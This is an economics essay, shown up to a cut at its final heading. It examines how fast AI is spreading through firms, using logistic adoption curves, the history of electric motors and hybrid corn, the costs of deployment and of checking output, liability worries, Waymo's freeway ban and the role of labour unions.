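David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the slow switch to electricity in factories mainly to money. Factories built for steam still worked, so their owners had little reason to replace them. Electricity from regional utilities didn't become much cheaper, after inflation, until about 1914 to 1917. In the 1920s, good conditions for investment led firms to build new plants, which they could design around unit drive, where each machine has its own electric motor.

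Productivity growth sped up after manufacturers put up the new buildings, not when they installed the first motors. Total factor productivity in American manufacturing, or output per combined unit of labour and capital, grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. David and Wright attribute the faster growth partly to electricity and partly to the end of mass immigration from Europe, which raised wages and so made employers choose and use their workers more carefully.

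### Computers and Solow's remark

David wrote his article in response to a puzzle that the economist Robert Solow had described in 1987: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." David replied that the effects of electricity would have been just as hard to find in 1900. On this view, offices in the 1980s had bought computers but still organised their work around paper, much as factories had once installed electric motors without reorganising production.

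*AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, November 2026) quotes Solow's remark in discussing very similar complaints about AI. A workplace consultant told Peck that at almost every company, individuals say AI makes them more productive, but the company sees no real results. For instance, AI has made it faster to write code, but no faster to work out what to do with the code.

The resemblance is real, but it doesn't establish that productivity will surge as it did in the 1920s, because a technology that was never going to raise productivity much would look the same in its early years. Economists who expect a delayed gain call the pattern a productivity J-curve, but David's history shows only that a large gain can follow a long delay.

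### Start, speed and ceiling

Economists often describe the spread of a technology with an S-shaped curve called the logistic curve:

*a(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))*

Here *a(t)* is the share of possible users who have adopted the technology by time *t*. *K* is the ceiling, the share at which adoption levels off, and *r* is the speed of adoption. *t₀* is the date when adoption reaches half the ceiling, so a later *t₀* shifts the whole curve to the right.

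The share of people using a technology, *a*, grows each year by roughly *r × a × (1 − a/K)*, where *r* is the initial growth rate and *K* is the ceiling on the share. Growth is slow at first because there are few users for others to copy or learn from. It is fastest when the share reaches half the ceiling, then slows as fewer potential users remain.

The main part of the climb runs from 10% to 90% of *K*. The formula gives *a* as 10% of *K* when *e^(−r(t − t₀))* equals 9, at *t = t₀ − ln(9)/r*, and as 90% when the same term equals 1/9, at *t = t₀ + ln(9)/r*. The climb therefore takes *2 × ln(9)/r*, or about *4.4/r*. That is about 4.4 years if *r* is 1 and 44 years if *r* is 0.1.

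In the first half of any S-curve, adoption gains more percentage points each year even if *r* never changes. If AI adoption rises by 5 points one year and 7 the next, that is horizontal acceleration, but it may be just what an ordinary technology does at this stage. A rise in *r* or *K* would be better evidence that something has changed.

#### Why corn spread faster in Iowa than in Alabama

The classic use of this curve is *Hybrid Corn* (Griliches, 1957), which fitted a separate curve to each of 31 American states. Hybrid corn is grown from seed produced by crossing inbred lines. Iowa reached 10% of its ceiling around 1936 and Alabama around 1948. Iowa had a speed of 1.02 and a ceiling of 100% of corn acreage, while Alabama had a speed of 0.51 and a ceiling of 80%. By the formula, going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling took 4.3 years in Iowa and 8.6 in Alabama.

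Griliches explained all three differences largely by profit. The starting dates depended on the seed producers, who had to breed new hybrids for each region and went first to the regions where they could sell the most. Southern farmers had no good hybrids to buy until the mid-1940s, so their late start does not mean they were slow to adopt.

Hybrid corn spread faster where farmers stood to gain more from it. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) explains that hybrids yielded about 15% to 20% more than ordinary corn nearly everywhere. A farm that harvested 50 bushels an acre gained 7.5 to 10 bushels, while one that harvested 20 gained only 3 or 4. Larger gains are also easier to notice, so farmers on good land needed less time to convince themselves. Even so, hardly any of them planted only hybrid seed the first time they tried it.

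The ceilings differed because hybrids didn't pay everywhere. In the western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas, where yields were low and unpredictable, the share levelled off at about 30% to 60%. Griliches expected such ceilings to rise if breeders developed better hybrids.

Much of this applies to AI. A roofing company that doesn't use AI may be slow to change, or it may lack a product that suits it, as Alabama farms did in 1940. Better models could also raise both the ceiling on adoption and its speed, in which case vertical acceleration would cause horizontal acceleration. The logistic curve leaves out this effect. Griliches later acknowledged that it treats time as "essentially exogenous", so adoption depends on the date and not on changes in the product or its price.

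### Fitting the curve to American firms

Suppose that 17.3% of American firms used AI in November 2025 and 24.6% did 0.88 years later, in the autumn of 2026. These figures are illustrative but close to those from the Census Bureau's survey, which were about 18% in late 2025 and early 2026 and in the low twenties by October.

On a logistic curve, *ln(a/(K − a))* rises in a straight line with slope *r*. If the ceiling is 100%, it rises from ln(17.3/82.7), or −1.56, to ln(24.6/75.4), or −1.12. That rise of 0.44 in 0.88 years makes *r* about 0.51, so the climb from 10% to 90% of firms takes 8.7 years. If the ceiling is 50%, the same two points give an *r* of 0.69, and the equivalent climb, from only 5% to 45% of firms, takes 6.4 years.

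The table compares these results with earlier technologies. The figure for motors comes from a curve through Devine's shares for 1909 (25%) and 1929 (78%), again with a ceiling of 100%.

| Technology | Share of what? | Ceiling | Speed (*r*) | Years from 10% to 90% of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid corn in Iowa | Corn acreage | 100% | 1.02 | 4.3 |
| Hybrid corn in Alabama | Corn acreage | 80% | 0.51 | 8.6 |
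| Hybrid corn in Tennessee | Corn acreage | 80% | 0.34 | 12.9 |
| Electric motors in US factories | Power for driving machines | 100% (assumed) | 0.12 | 37 |
| AI in US firms | Firms with any use | 100% (assumed) | 0.51 | 8.7 |
| AI in US firms | Firms with any use | 50% (assumed) | 0.69 | 6.4 |

If every firm will eventually use AI, it is spreading about four times as fast as electric motors did and at the same speed as hybrid corn did in Alabama. The comparison somewhat favors AI, because the corn and motor figures measure the share of work that had switched to the new technology, while the AI figure counts all firms that use AI at all.

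The AI rows also rest on only two data points, which can't determine the curve's three unknowns. A curve with any ceiling above 24.6% can fit both points exactly. With a ceiling of 30%, for example, the climb takes 3.2 years and is nearly over.

Another year of data may do little to show whether AI use will level off at 50% or 100% of firms. The curve with a ceiling of 100% predicts that 35% of firms will use AI in the autumn of 2027, and the one with a ceiling of 50% predicts 33%. A noisy survey could easily miss that difference. The predictions don't differ clearly until the autumn of 2028, when they are 47% and 40%.

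The estimate is also sensitive to small changes in the inputs. Baily, Byrne and colleagues report in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* that roughly 17% of firms in the Census Bureau's survey used AI in March 2026. If that figure replaces the November one, almost the same growth occurs in a shorter period, about seven months, and the estimated time to reach 90% of firms falls from 8.7 years to a little over five.

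More data points make the curve useful. The curve for electric motors, which uses only the figures for 1909 and 1929, gives 52% for 1919, and David and Wright put the actual share at just over 50%. It is less accurate for 1899, giving 9% when the actual share was less than 5%. Extrapolating from the slow early years would have worked even less well.

### How long inventions take to reach a country

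The broadest evidence on how fast technologies spread comes from *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010), which covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. This "adoption lag" ends when a technology arrives in a country, so it doesn't include the time the technology then takes to spread from the first users to everyone else.

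An earlier version of the paper, by Comin and Hobijn (2008), has a slightly higher average of 47 years and breaks it down by technology. Steamships and motor ships took 118 years on average, electricity 57, telephones 54 and cars 46. Personal computers took 14 years and the internet 8. Countries adopted a technology 4.3 years faster for each decade later it was invented, a trend that began long before computers.

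Comin and Hobijn point out that the lag can't keep shrinking forever. If it continued to fall by 4.3 years per decade from the internet's 8 years, it would reach zero for technologies invented around 2002 and be negative for anything newer.

The lags are also estimates. Comin and Hobijn inferred each arrival date from how sharply growth in the technology's use was slowing, rather than taking it from historical records. The method relies on the tendency of use to grow very fast just after a technology arrives and more slowly later. It gave plausible and precise estimates for 836 of the 1,278 country-technology pairs they tried. Their list consists of major technologies that caught on, so it is a poor guide to the odds that a new one will.

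Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the method to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years. Some newer technologies still arrived slowly. Electric cars took 37 years and solar power took 56, while fourth-generation (4G) mobile networks took 2.

Part of this contrast comes from definitions. The 4G data include everyone who lives within reach of a network, whether or not they own a phone. The timeline for electric cars starts with a 1973 General Motors prototype, built decades before most people could buy a practical electric car.

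Whether AI has the shortest lag in history likewise depends heavily on what counts as its invention. It took about 70 years to reach ordinary offices if counted from the first research programmes of the 1950s, but only five or six if counted from 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

A country can get a technology early and still use it little. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, found that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they get new technologies, but falling further behind in how much they use them. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use a typical technology about 53% as intensively as advanced ones, although they have caught up in mobile networks.

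*Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito) found that technologies don't follow an S-shaped logistic curve once the data include how intensively people use them. The curve in the worked example may therefore describe how many firms use AI, but it shouldn't serve as a forecast of how much work AI will do.

### Is AI spreading faster than anything before it?

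Some data do show AI breaking with the historical pattern. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues, 2026) fits S-shaped curves to the spread of mobile phones, personal computers, electric cars and conversational AI. The first three began slowly, as expected. Conversational AI grew very quickly from the beginning, which the paper calls "hyper-growth".

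However, their measure for AI is the number of people who speak a language that at least one ready-to-use model covers. When a developer releases a model that works in Hindi, hundreds of millions more people are counted that day, including those who have never heard of it. For phones and computers, the usual measure is how many people own one. The study is good evidence that developers can make AI available at record speed, but it doesn't measure how fast people start using it.

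Surveys of workers measure actual use more directly. Baily and colleagues cite a Gallup poll from the end of 2025, three years after the release of ChatGPT, in which half of American workers had used AI at work but only 13% used it daily. This gives some support to sceptics of rapid diffusion, since trying a free chatbot takes a minute and requires no commitment, while a factory owner who installed even one motor had to spend money and think about where to put it.

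The sceptics' reply is only partly convincing, because AI seems to have started quickly in depth of use as well as in sign-ups. In the estimates that Narayanan used, generative AI already assisted with 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Factories were at a similar stage with electric motors in 1899, about 16 years after the first factory used one, when motors supplied less than 5% of factory power. The comparison is rough, since one measure is a share of work hours and the other is a share of power.

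AI is not spreading faster than every earlier technology. Even if we count every firm that uses AI at all, it is spreading only half as fast as hybrid corn did in Iowa. AI also has yet to go through the later stage of adoption in which manufacturers had to rethink their buildings to use electric motors. During that stage, motors took 20 years to go from less than 5% to about half of factory power.

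### Why AI might not follow electricity

The most obvious difference is that AI needs no new wiring, because most offices already have computers and an internet connection. Factories had to wait for power stations and cheap electricity. An AI supplier can also improve the product for every customer at once, while a mill that installed a motor in 1895 still had the same motor ten years later. AI does need data centres, but customers don't have to build them. Baily and colleagues describe the cost of running models as a limit on the use of AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision.

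This should shorten the wait before a firm can start, and it probably explains much of AI's early speed. It helps less with reorganizing work afterwards. Wires and motors were available for decades before most manufacturers changed their factory layouts, and the new layouts brought the largest gains. A bank's equivalent would be redesigning how it approves loans, including who checks each decision and who is responsible if it goes wrong. Peck reports that some banks are holding off on such changes because they fear hacks, or having to pay for purchases that an AI agent made without the customer's consent.

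Unlike the earlier technologies on the list, AI may also be able to speed up the redesign. An AI agent can read a company's files, write the software that connects two old databases and draft new instructions for the staff. If old systems and a shortage of programmers hold a firm back, AI could remove much of the delay by itself, and the 37 years that electric motors needed would be a poor guide to how long AI will take.

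This kind of help does less for a firm whose managers can't agree on who should give up which part of their job. Old buildings were also only part of the reason electrification was slow. Their owners sensibly kept using what still worked, and a firm with a tolerable way of processing invoices can do the same, however easy the new system is to install.

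## Why do firms leave capable AI unused?

A subscription to a leading AI model costs very little compared with an employee's pay, but making the model useful costs more than the subscription. Someone has to adapt it to the firm's work, give it the right records, check its output and take responsibility for its mistakes. Any one of these can cost more than the labour the model saves.

### The last mile

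Economists call the work of fitting a general AI system to one particular job the "last mile", a phrase borrowed from telephone and delivery networks, where the final stretch to each customer's door is often the most expensive. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* summarises the best-known attempt to measure the cost of this work, an MIT study by Svanberg and colleagues (2024).

Researchers studied computer vision, software that interprets images, because its costs were much better understood than those of language models. From a US government database of occupations, they picked 414 tasks that such software could do in some way. They asked people who do these tasks how accurate a replacement would have to be, estimated the cost of building a system that accurate, and compared that cost with the workers' pay. About 80% of the tasks were technically possible to automate, but at the costs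 of the time, automation was worth the money for only 23% of them, weighted by pay.

The main reason is that most firms are too small to save much money with AI. Brookings gives the example of a bakery with five bakers, who each cost $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients. That checking costs $2,880 a year per baker, so a system that took over all of it would save the bakery at most $14,400 a year.

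Suppose a custom system costs $300,000 to build, lasts five years and needs $30,000 of maintenance a year. That comes to $90,000 a year, however many bakers the firm employs. If the system saves $2,880 a year per baker, the firm needs just over 31 bakers to break even. Brookings calls this the "minimum viable scale".

Now suppose that a general model can already judge flour from a photograph. Connecting it to the bakery's stock system costs $15,000, or $3,000 a year when spread over five years. Cameras and usage fees add $400 a year per baker. The table uses these made-up prices to compare the two options for a small and a large bakery.

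| Per year | 5 bakers | 500 bakers |
|---|---|---|
| Pay spent on checking ingredients | $14,400 | $1,440,000 |
| Cost of a custom system | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Gain from a custom system | −$75,600 | $1,350,000 |
| Cost of a general model | $5,000 | $203,000 |
| Gain from a general model | $9,400 | $1,237,000 |

With the general model, the break-even point falls from 32 bakers to two. The large bakery is still slightly better off with its custom system, so in this example cheap general models matter mainly to small firms.

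The small bakery may not gain even the $9,400. Six per cent of an eight-hour shift is 29 minutes, which across five bakers adds up to 0.3 of a job. That is too little to let the bakery dismiss anyone, so it gains only if the bakers fill those minutes with something useful. The large bakery frees up the equivalent of 30 full-time jobs, so it can hire fewer people.

#### How much have general models changed?

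More automation becomes worthwhile when firms share a system. Brookings estimates that automation would be worthwhile for up to 88% of vision work, rather than 23%, if suppliers sold each system to a whole industry at competitive prices.

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same MIT group, found an even bigger gap. If every firm had to build its own systems, only 10.8% of vision tasks, measured by pay, would be worth automating, and more than 99.99% of firms would automate nothing. If each industry shared its systems, the share of tasks worth automating would rise to 96.7%. Vision tasks are a small part of the economy, so even automating nearly all of them would affect less than 4% of total pay.

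General models come close to the shared case because one developer spreads the cost of training over millions of customers. The biggest barrier in the 2024 study has therefore probably shrunk a great deal. But Li and colleagues treat an industry as a single customer, which seems to leave out what each bakery would spend on its own cameras and connections, so their 96.7% is better read as an upper limit.

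Cheaper computing can't remove the cost of installing an AI system. Suppose a system costs $100,000, half for computing and half for the people who install it. If computing becomes six times cheaper, the total falls to about $58,000. Another sixfold fall lowers it only to about $51,000, because the installers still cost $50,000. Brookings makes the same point about the costs of data and staff, and adds that costs have to fall exponentially for the share of tasks worth automating to rise at a constant rate.

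High accuracy is also disproportionately expensive. Li and colleagues estimate that a small system for a yes-or-no task, such as spotting a defect, can replace about 80% of the human work time. With four times the data, five times the training steps and a model 20 times the size, the share rises to 91%. For a task with 500 possible answers, the same increase raises the share from 35% to 75%.

The cheapest choice is therefore often to automate most of a task and have a person do the rest. In the industry-wide case, software could take over nearly all of an airport screener's visual work, but less than half of a zoologist's, which involves telling apart about 250 kinds of animal.

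Fast improvement also gives firms a reason to wait. A bakery with 40 bakers would gain $25,200 a year from the custom system in the example. If a general model can do the same job a year later, the bakery will have spent $300,000 on something it no longer needs. Vertical acceleration can therefore slow the spread of AI for a while, because it makes it riskier to invest in fitting the current model to a job.

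### Reorganising the work

Before a technology yields a return, a firm has to spend on data, training, software and reorganising work. Economists call this spending complementary investment, and installing the system is only part of it. Suppose an insurer's AI system drafts a claim assessment in two minutes instead of an hour, but every draft then waits three days for a supervisor's signature. The customer still waits about three days. To shorten that wait, the insurer has to decide which assessments can go out unsigned, and the supervisor may lose a large part of the job.

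Executives often describe this sort of problem. At a private dinner Peck describes, one human resources executive had inherited a $10 million AI bill with no clear explanation of what the company had gained from it. Others thought that whole workflows might need a redesign. Rob Hornby, co-head of the consulting firm AlixPartners, told Peck that almost every company in the world needs "a substantive transformation", which he called a "massive creator of demand". Hornby has a financial interest in this claim because AlixPartners sells transformations, but the human resources executive had no such interest in describing the bill.

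In the filing for its stock market listing, which it made public in October 2026, Anthropic also names "the natural resistance to change within organizations" as an obstacle to its growth. A company about to sell shares has reason not to tell investors that its customers are slow to change, so the admission is some evidence that this resistance is real.

A developer's filing is weak evidence that resistance to change keeps firms from using AI, because companies list every risk they can think of in these filings to protect themselves from lawsuits. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic's list of risks runs to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Developers also have a reason to favor this explanation, since it lets them blame customers rather than the product.

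Kikuchi (2026), in *The Innovation Tax*, used data on 809 American financial institutions to estimate the disruption. Adopting generative AI cut return on equity, or yearly profit as a share of the shareholders' money, by an estimated 5.17 percentage points at smaller banks and 1.29 points at larger ones.

Fixed costs plausibly hurt small banks more, but the estimated loss is implausibly large. Banks typically earn a return of around 10%, so a small bank would have lost about half its profit by adopting AI. Kikuchi counted a bank as an adopter if its financial filings mentioned generative AI, which a bank can do without installing anything. The study also dates the change from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when interest rates were rising fast and putting pressure on many small banks. Separating the effect of AI from the effect of interest rates would take much better data.

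### Scattered data

An AI system can't explain a customer's discount if the contract is in one database, the complaints are in another and the reason for the discount is in a salesperson's head. *The Deployment Wall* (Costa, 2026) lists scattered data first among six obstacles that firms meet after choosing a model. The others are access rights, security and compliance, governance, managing change and controlling costs.

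An assistant connected to all of a firm's data could show a trainee what the directors earn, unless it checks who is asking and what that person may see. Most office programs get this information from a single company login, but Costa cites evidence that most corporate connections to generative AI don't use one.

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that much of the knowledge in organisations is tacit, meaning that experienced staff have it but nobody has written it down. They expect AI systems to learn it separately in each industry, and sometimes in each firm, because privacy worries and laws stop firms from pooling their data. A model that has learned one hospital's unwritten routines may have to learn new ones at the next.

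Costa describes an AI project as passing through six stages, with some projects failing at each. If 60% of projects pass each stage, for example, just under 5% (0.6⁶) complete all six. Costa argues that this attrition explains a much-quoted finding from MIT's Project NANDA that about 95% of companies' generative AI pilots had no measurable effect on profit.

The calculation can produce any failure rate, depending on the percentage chosen for each stage. With 80% at each stage, 26% of projects would succeed. Costa acknowledges that the rates are illustrative. A pilot can also succeed without measurably affecting profit, since many are too small to show up in a company's accounts. Costa works for HCLTech, which sells IT services to companies with these problems. The list of obstacles is plausible and useful, but it comes from professional experience, so we can't tell from it how much each obstacle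 matters.

### The cost of checking

Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* reports that 55% of 820 decision makers surveyed in early 2026 named reliability and hallucinations (made-up answers) as a top challenge in adopting generative AI, and 53% named privacy and security. The result seems plausible, although Futurum is an analyst firm that advises the technology industry, and people don't always know what is holding their company back.

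An unreliable system can still save time if someone checks its work. Suppose a person takes an hour to write a report. AI writes it almost instantly, the person takes 15 minutes to check it, and 10% of the reports are so bad that the person has to rewrite them from scratch. The average report then takes 15 + 0.1 × 60 = 21 minutes, which saves 39 minutes.

If a better model gets only 1% of reports wrong, the average falls to 15.6 minutes. Cutting errors by nine tenths saves only about five more minutes, because the firm still checks every report. Most of the remaining time savings come when the firm can stop checking.

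Whether a firm can stop checking depends on how much damage an uncaught mistake does. With the first model, skipping the check makes sense only if that damage is less than the loss of 21 ÷ 0.1 = 210 minutes of work, or three and a half hours. With the better model, the limit rises to 15.6 ÷ 0.01 = 1,560 minutes, or 26 hours. A clumsy internal summary falls under that limit, but a wrong drug dose or an invented court case in a legal filing does not. The same improvement can therefore transform the work of one office and barely affect another.

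Checking is harder when mistakes are in unexpected places. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes AI's abilities as "jagged", because leading systems excel at some difficult tasks but fail at simpler ones, such as recovering from basic errors in a long piece of work. A manager reviewing a junior employee's work can skim the easy parts, but that is less safe with AI. Models have improved a lot since the report came out in February 2026, but the results of *Humanity's First Exam* suggest that their abilities are still uneven.

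### Who pays when it goes wrong?

Banks have good reason to fear that AI agents will make unwanted purchases. A clerk who falls for a trick may lose one customer's money, but a trick that works on one copy of an AI agent will probably work on every copy, so the bank could lose money from thousands of accounts in an afternoon. Kikuchi extends this worry to the whole banking system, where many banks using the same few models could all fail in the same way at once.

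A small chance of a huge loss can outweigh a steady gain. Suppose an AI agent saves a bank $1 on each of a million purchases a year, but creates a 1% chance each year of a $200 million breach. That risk costs the bank an average of $2 million a year, twice what the agent saves. A better model may be harder to fool, but attackers will also have better models.

Legal uncertainty makes this worse, because a bank that doesn't know whether it, the developer or the customer will pay has to plan for the worst case. Hornby told Peck that anyone who thinks they might be liable "is just stopping the activity". If that is right, a court ruling or a contract that settled who pays could restart some of these projects without any change to the AI. A ruling against the banks could also end them for good.

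Regulation also directly limits the use of AI in some fields. The US Food and Drug Administration oversees medical devices, for instance, and the European Union's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk uses. Narayanan and Kapoor generally favour such oversight but accept that concerns about it turning into "runaway bureaucracy" are credible. After a regulator approves one version of a product, the developer may also need approval for the next, which is a bigger burden when new models come out every few months.

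Regulation does not explain most unused AI. The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems don't start to apply until December 2027, so at most they have discouraged firms in advance. Regulators also allow everyday uses, such as a roofing company writing its quotes with a chatbot.

### Willingness to learn

Some workers who don't use AI for a task their colleagues use it for may lack access to a suitable tool. But people in the same job also differ in how much effort they will put into learning a new tool.

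Leaving capable AI unused can be rational. If a tool takes ten hours of practice to learn and saves 15 minutes a week, it takes 40 weeks to recover the time, and by then the firm may have switched to a different tool. If a better model saves two hours a week, it takes only five weeks, so learning to use it is more attractive.

Employees who learn to use AI don't always benefit from it. An accountant who finishes early thanks to AI may just get more accounts to do, and may wonder whether the firm will need as many accountants next year. Unless the employer promises employees a share of the gain, or a union agreement provides one, they might sensibly avoid learning the tool, or learn it and keep quiet about it.

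Managers can be reluctant too. Jeff Christian, who runs an executive recruiting firm, told Peck that some companies are replacing 20% to 30% of their leadership team because those executives "can't make the jump into AI". As a recruiter, Christian has an incentive to talk up this trend, and Peck gives no figures for how many companies are replacing executives for this reason.

### Speed limits where mistakes can kill

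Narayanan and Kapoor's most specific argument for slow diffusion concerns safety-critical work. Developers can't foresee every condition a complex system will meet, so they have to expand its use gradually and learn from what goes wrong. Each stage supplies data for improving the system, but safety limits how much larger the next stage can be. Regulators often enforce these limits. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that slow diffusion will remain the norm wherever errors have serious consequences.

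A good example is a tool from the hospital software company Epic that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors a flood of false alarms. Its training data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the sepsis, so the tool had partly learned to detect cases that doctors had already spotted, which doesn't help them find the ones they've missed.

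Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at about 50 kinds of software that make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether they will commit another crime. Most still use simple, decades-old statistical methods. They think safety is a major reason, because a simple formula is easier to inspect. Tight budgets and old contracts could produce the same pattern, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the reasons for such delays need more study.

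#### Waymo's record

Driverless taxis are a good test of the argument because they are safety-critical, closely regulated and already in wide use. Waymo had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same cities. Crashes that killed or seriously injured someone were 95% less common.

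Waymo did the comparison itself, but used crash reports that federal rules require. The most debatable step is raising the human rate to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%, so the main result holds. Another limitation, according to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), is that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

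Waymo's service has also grown quickly. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, it went from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, doubling about every five months. At that rate, it would have passed a million rides a week by early 2026.

Waymo's weekly rides have been taking longer to double. In November 2026, Waymo was giving a little over half a million rides a week, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), so the latest doubling took up to 19 months. Weekly rides still rose by at least 13,000 a month during that time, compared with about 10,000 a month in the earlier period. Safety isn't the only possible reason for the slower doubling, since Waymo also has to buy, equip and maintain every car.

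#### The freeway ban

Waymo had to stop using freeways twice in 2026. The first pause came in May, after several cars drove into sections closed for construction (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). One passenger wrote of feeling "utterly helpless" as the car went through the cones. Waymo issued a recall and updated the software to handle road closures better, and the cars returned to the freeways around the end of July (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*).

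The update didn't solve the problem. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. In another incident, a Waymo tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic. The DMV called the repeated incursions an imminent hazard and said the restriction would stay until Waymo showed that it had fixed the problem.

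The order banning Waymo from freeways applies only in California. Waymo itself extended the pause to its other freeway markets, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Before the pause, Waymo allowed freeway driving in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

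Waymo's excellent crash record is a poor argument against the ban, because the comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways. The average could also look good, with few crashes at city intersections, while the cars remained a danger to road workers behind cones.

The episode supports Narayanan and Kapoor's account of how safety-critical systems improve. The cars still had a dangerous weakness after all those miles, and a repair that seemed good enough in July had failed on real roads by November. More testing in simulation might have caught the problem, but that was also true in May.

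The forecast of slow diffusion fits this case less well. Waymo's rides increased about fiftyfold in three and a half years, and the ban didn't affect its service on city streets. The DMV imposed the ban because the cars repeatedly drove into places where people were working, not because they were new or hard to understand. If Waymo's software could reliably recognise a closed lane, the stated reason for the restriction would disappear. Safety concerns do limit how fast the cars can spread, but in this case more capable software would raise that limit.

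Slowing the adoption of AI can also cause harm. Waymo calculates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. If that is roughly right, keeping such cars off city streets would lead to more injuries, although nobody could tell which ones the cars would have prevented.

### Which barriers would a better model remove?

The table sorts the barriers by what would happen to them if only the models improved. The order is a judgement, and several barriers could be placed a row or two higher or lower.

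| Barrier | Effect of a better model | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training a separate system for each task | Mostly removes it | A general model can often do the task without special training |
| Checking low-stakes work | Mostly removes it | Mistakes become rare enough to tolerate |
| Driving into closed lanes | Removes it | The cars can't yet do this reliably |
| Checking high-stakes work | Eases it | Even rare mistakes cost more than the check |
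| Scattered data and old software | Eases it | AI can connect databases, but can't read what nobody wrote down |
| Learning to use the tool | Eases it | Bigger savings repay the effort sooner |
| Security | Eases it, at best | Attackers get better models too |
| Regulatory approval | Eases it | Good results help, but trials and reviews take time |
| Uncertainty about who pays for mistakes | Leaves it untouched | Courts, lawmakers and contracts decide this |
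| Rules on who may see which data | Leaves them untouched | Someone at the firm has to set them |
| Deciding who gives up which part of a job | Leaves it untouched | The people involved have conflicting interests |

Several barriers usually apply to the same project, so removing one may have no visible effect at first. A hospital that gets a more accurate diagnostic model still can't use it if its lawyers object. When the lawyers agree, the hospital may adopt AI diagnosis quickly, and an outsider could easily credit the latest model for a change that an older one had already made possible.

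New firms avoid some of these barriers. A start-up insurer has no old databases to connect and no supervisors' jobs to redesign, though it faces the same courts and regulators as established insurers. American factories gained most from electric motors once manufacturers put up new buildings, and some of AI's spread may likewise come only as new firms take customers from old ones.

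## How do organised workers slow or shape adoption?

Labour organisation, which includes unions, works councils and professional bodies, can speed up the adoption of a technology as well as slow it down. US dockworkers' unions have done both while trying to protect their members from machines. In 1960, dockworkers on the West Coast gave up many of the rules that had held back machines on the docks in return for a $29 million fund. In 2025, dockworkers on the East Coast ratified a contract that keeps fully automated equipment out of their ports until 2030.

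### Clauses, strikes, laws and licences

Unions can slow a technology most directly with a contract clause that forbids replacing people with it. A clause that fixes staffing can have almost the same effect. If a contract requires eight people in a ship's hold, a forklift that lets four do the work saves nothing on wages, so the employer may not buy it.

Other clauses only require the employer to give notice or to consult. These rarely stop a technology, but they give workers time to object or bargain. In Germany, by contrast, an employer needs the consent of its works council, which the staff elect, before it introduces technology that can monitor them. When one company let its staff use ChatGPT through private accounts, the works council asked the Hamburg Labour Court to step in. The court refused in January 2024, partly because the employer couldn't see what anyone typed. A company account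 that records every prompt would be harder to introduce without consent, so the rule may do more to push firms towards informal use of AI than to reduce use.

The power of a strike depends on who can stop the work, and that may be a very small group. In November 2026, about 250 security guards were close to striking at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. The guards make up about 2% of their union's workforce there, according to Schuler (2026) in *More Than 110 Trade Groups Urge Deal as LA-Long Beach Port Strike*. But the six terminals in the dispute handle about 85% of Long Beach's cargo and 33% of Los Angeles's, and thousands of other dockworkers could have refused to cross the guards' picket lines.

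An employer who has been through a dispute like the guards' will be more reluctant to start one over machines, even though the guards' dispute wasn't about automation. It might also want more machines, because they don't go on strike. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* claims that East Coast port employers want automation partly to reduce the effect of strikes. Labor Notes writes for union activists, but the motive is plausible, so the threat of a strike can delay automation in the short run while making it more attractive to employers in the long run.

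Unions can also ask lawmakers for what they can't get from employers. The Teamsters, who represent truck drivers, twice helped get a bill through California's legislature that would have required a human driver in heavy self-driving trucks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it both times, in 2023 and 2024. A less direct approach is to ask for stronger bargaining rights. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* recommends the PRO Act, a federal bill that would make it easier to form a union, on the grounds that workers are best placed to see how AI affects their jobs and need "countervailing power" in a labour market that already favours employers.

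Professional licences apply whether or not anyone bargains. Work that only a licensed person may do stays with that person however good the software gets. Illinois passed a law in August 2025 that forbids AI from providing therapy but lets licensed therapists use it for paperwork. Often, though, a licence still leaves room for AI and only limits the savings from it. A radiologist who must sign every report can still let AI write the first draft and get through twice as many reports.

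### When workers claim a share of the gains

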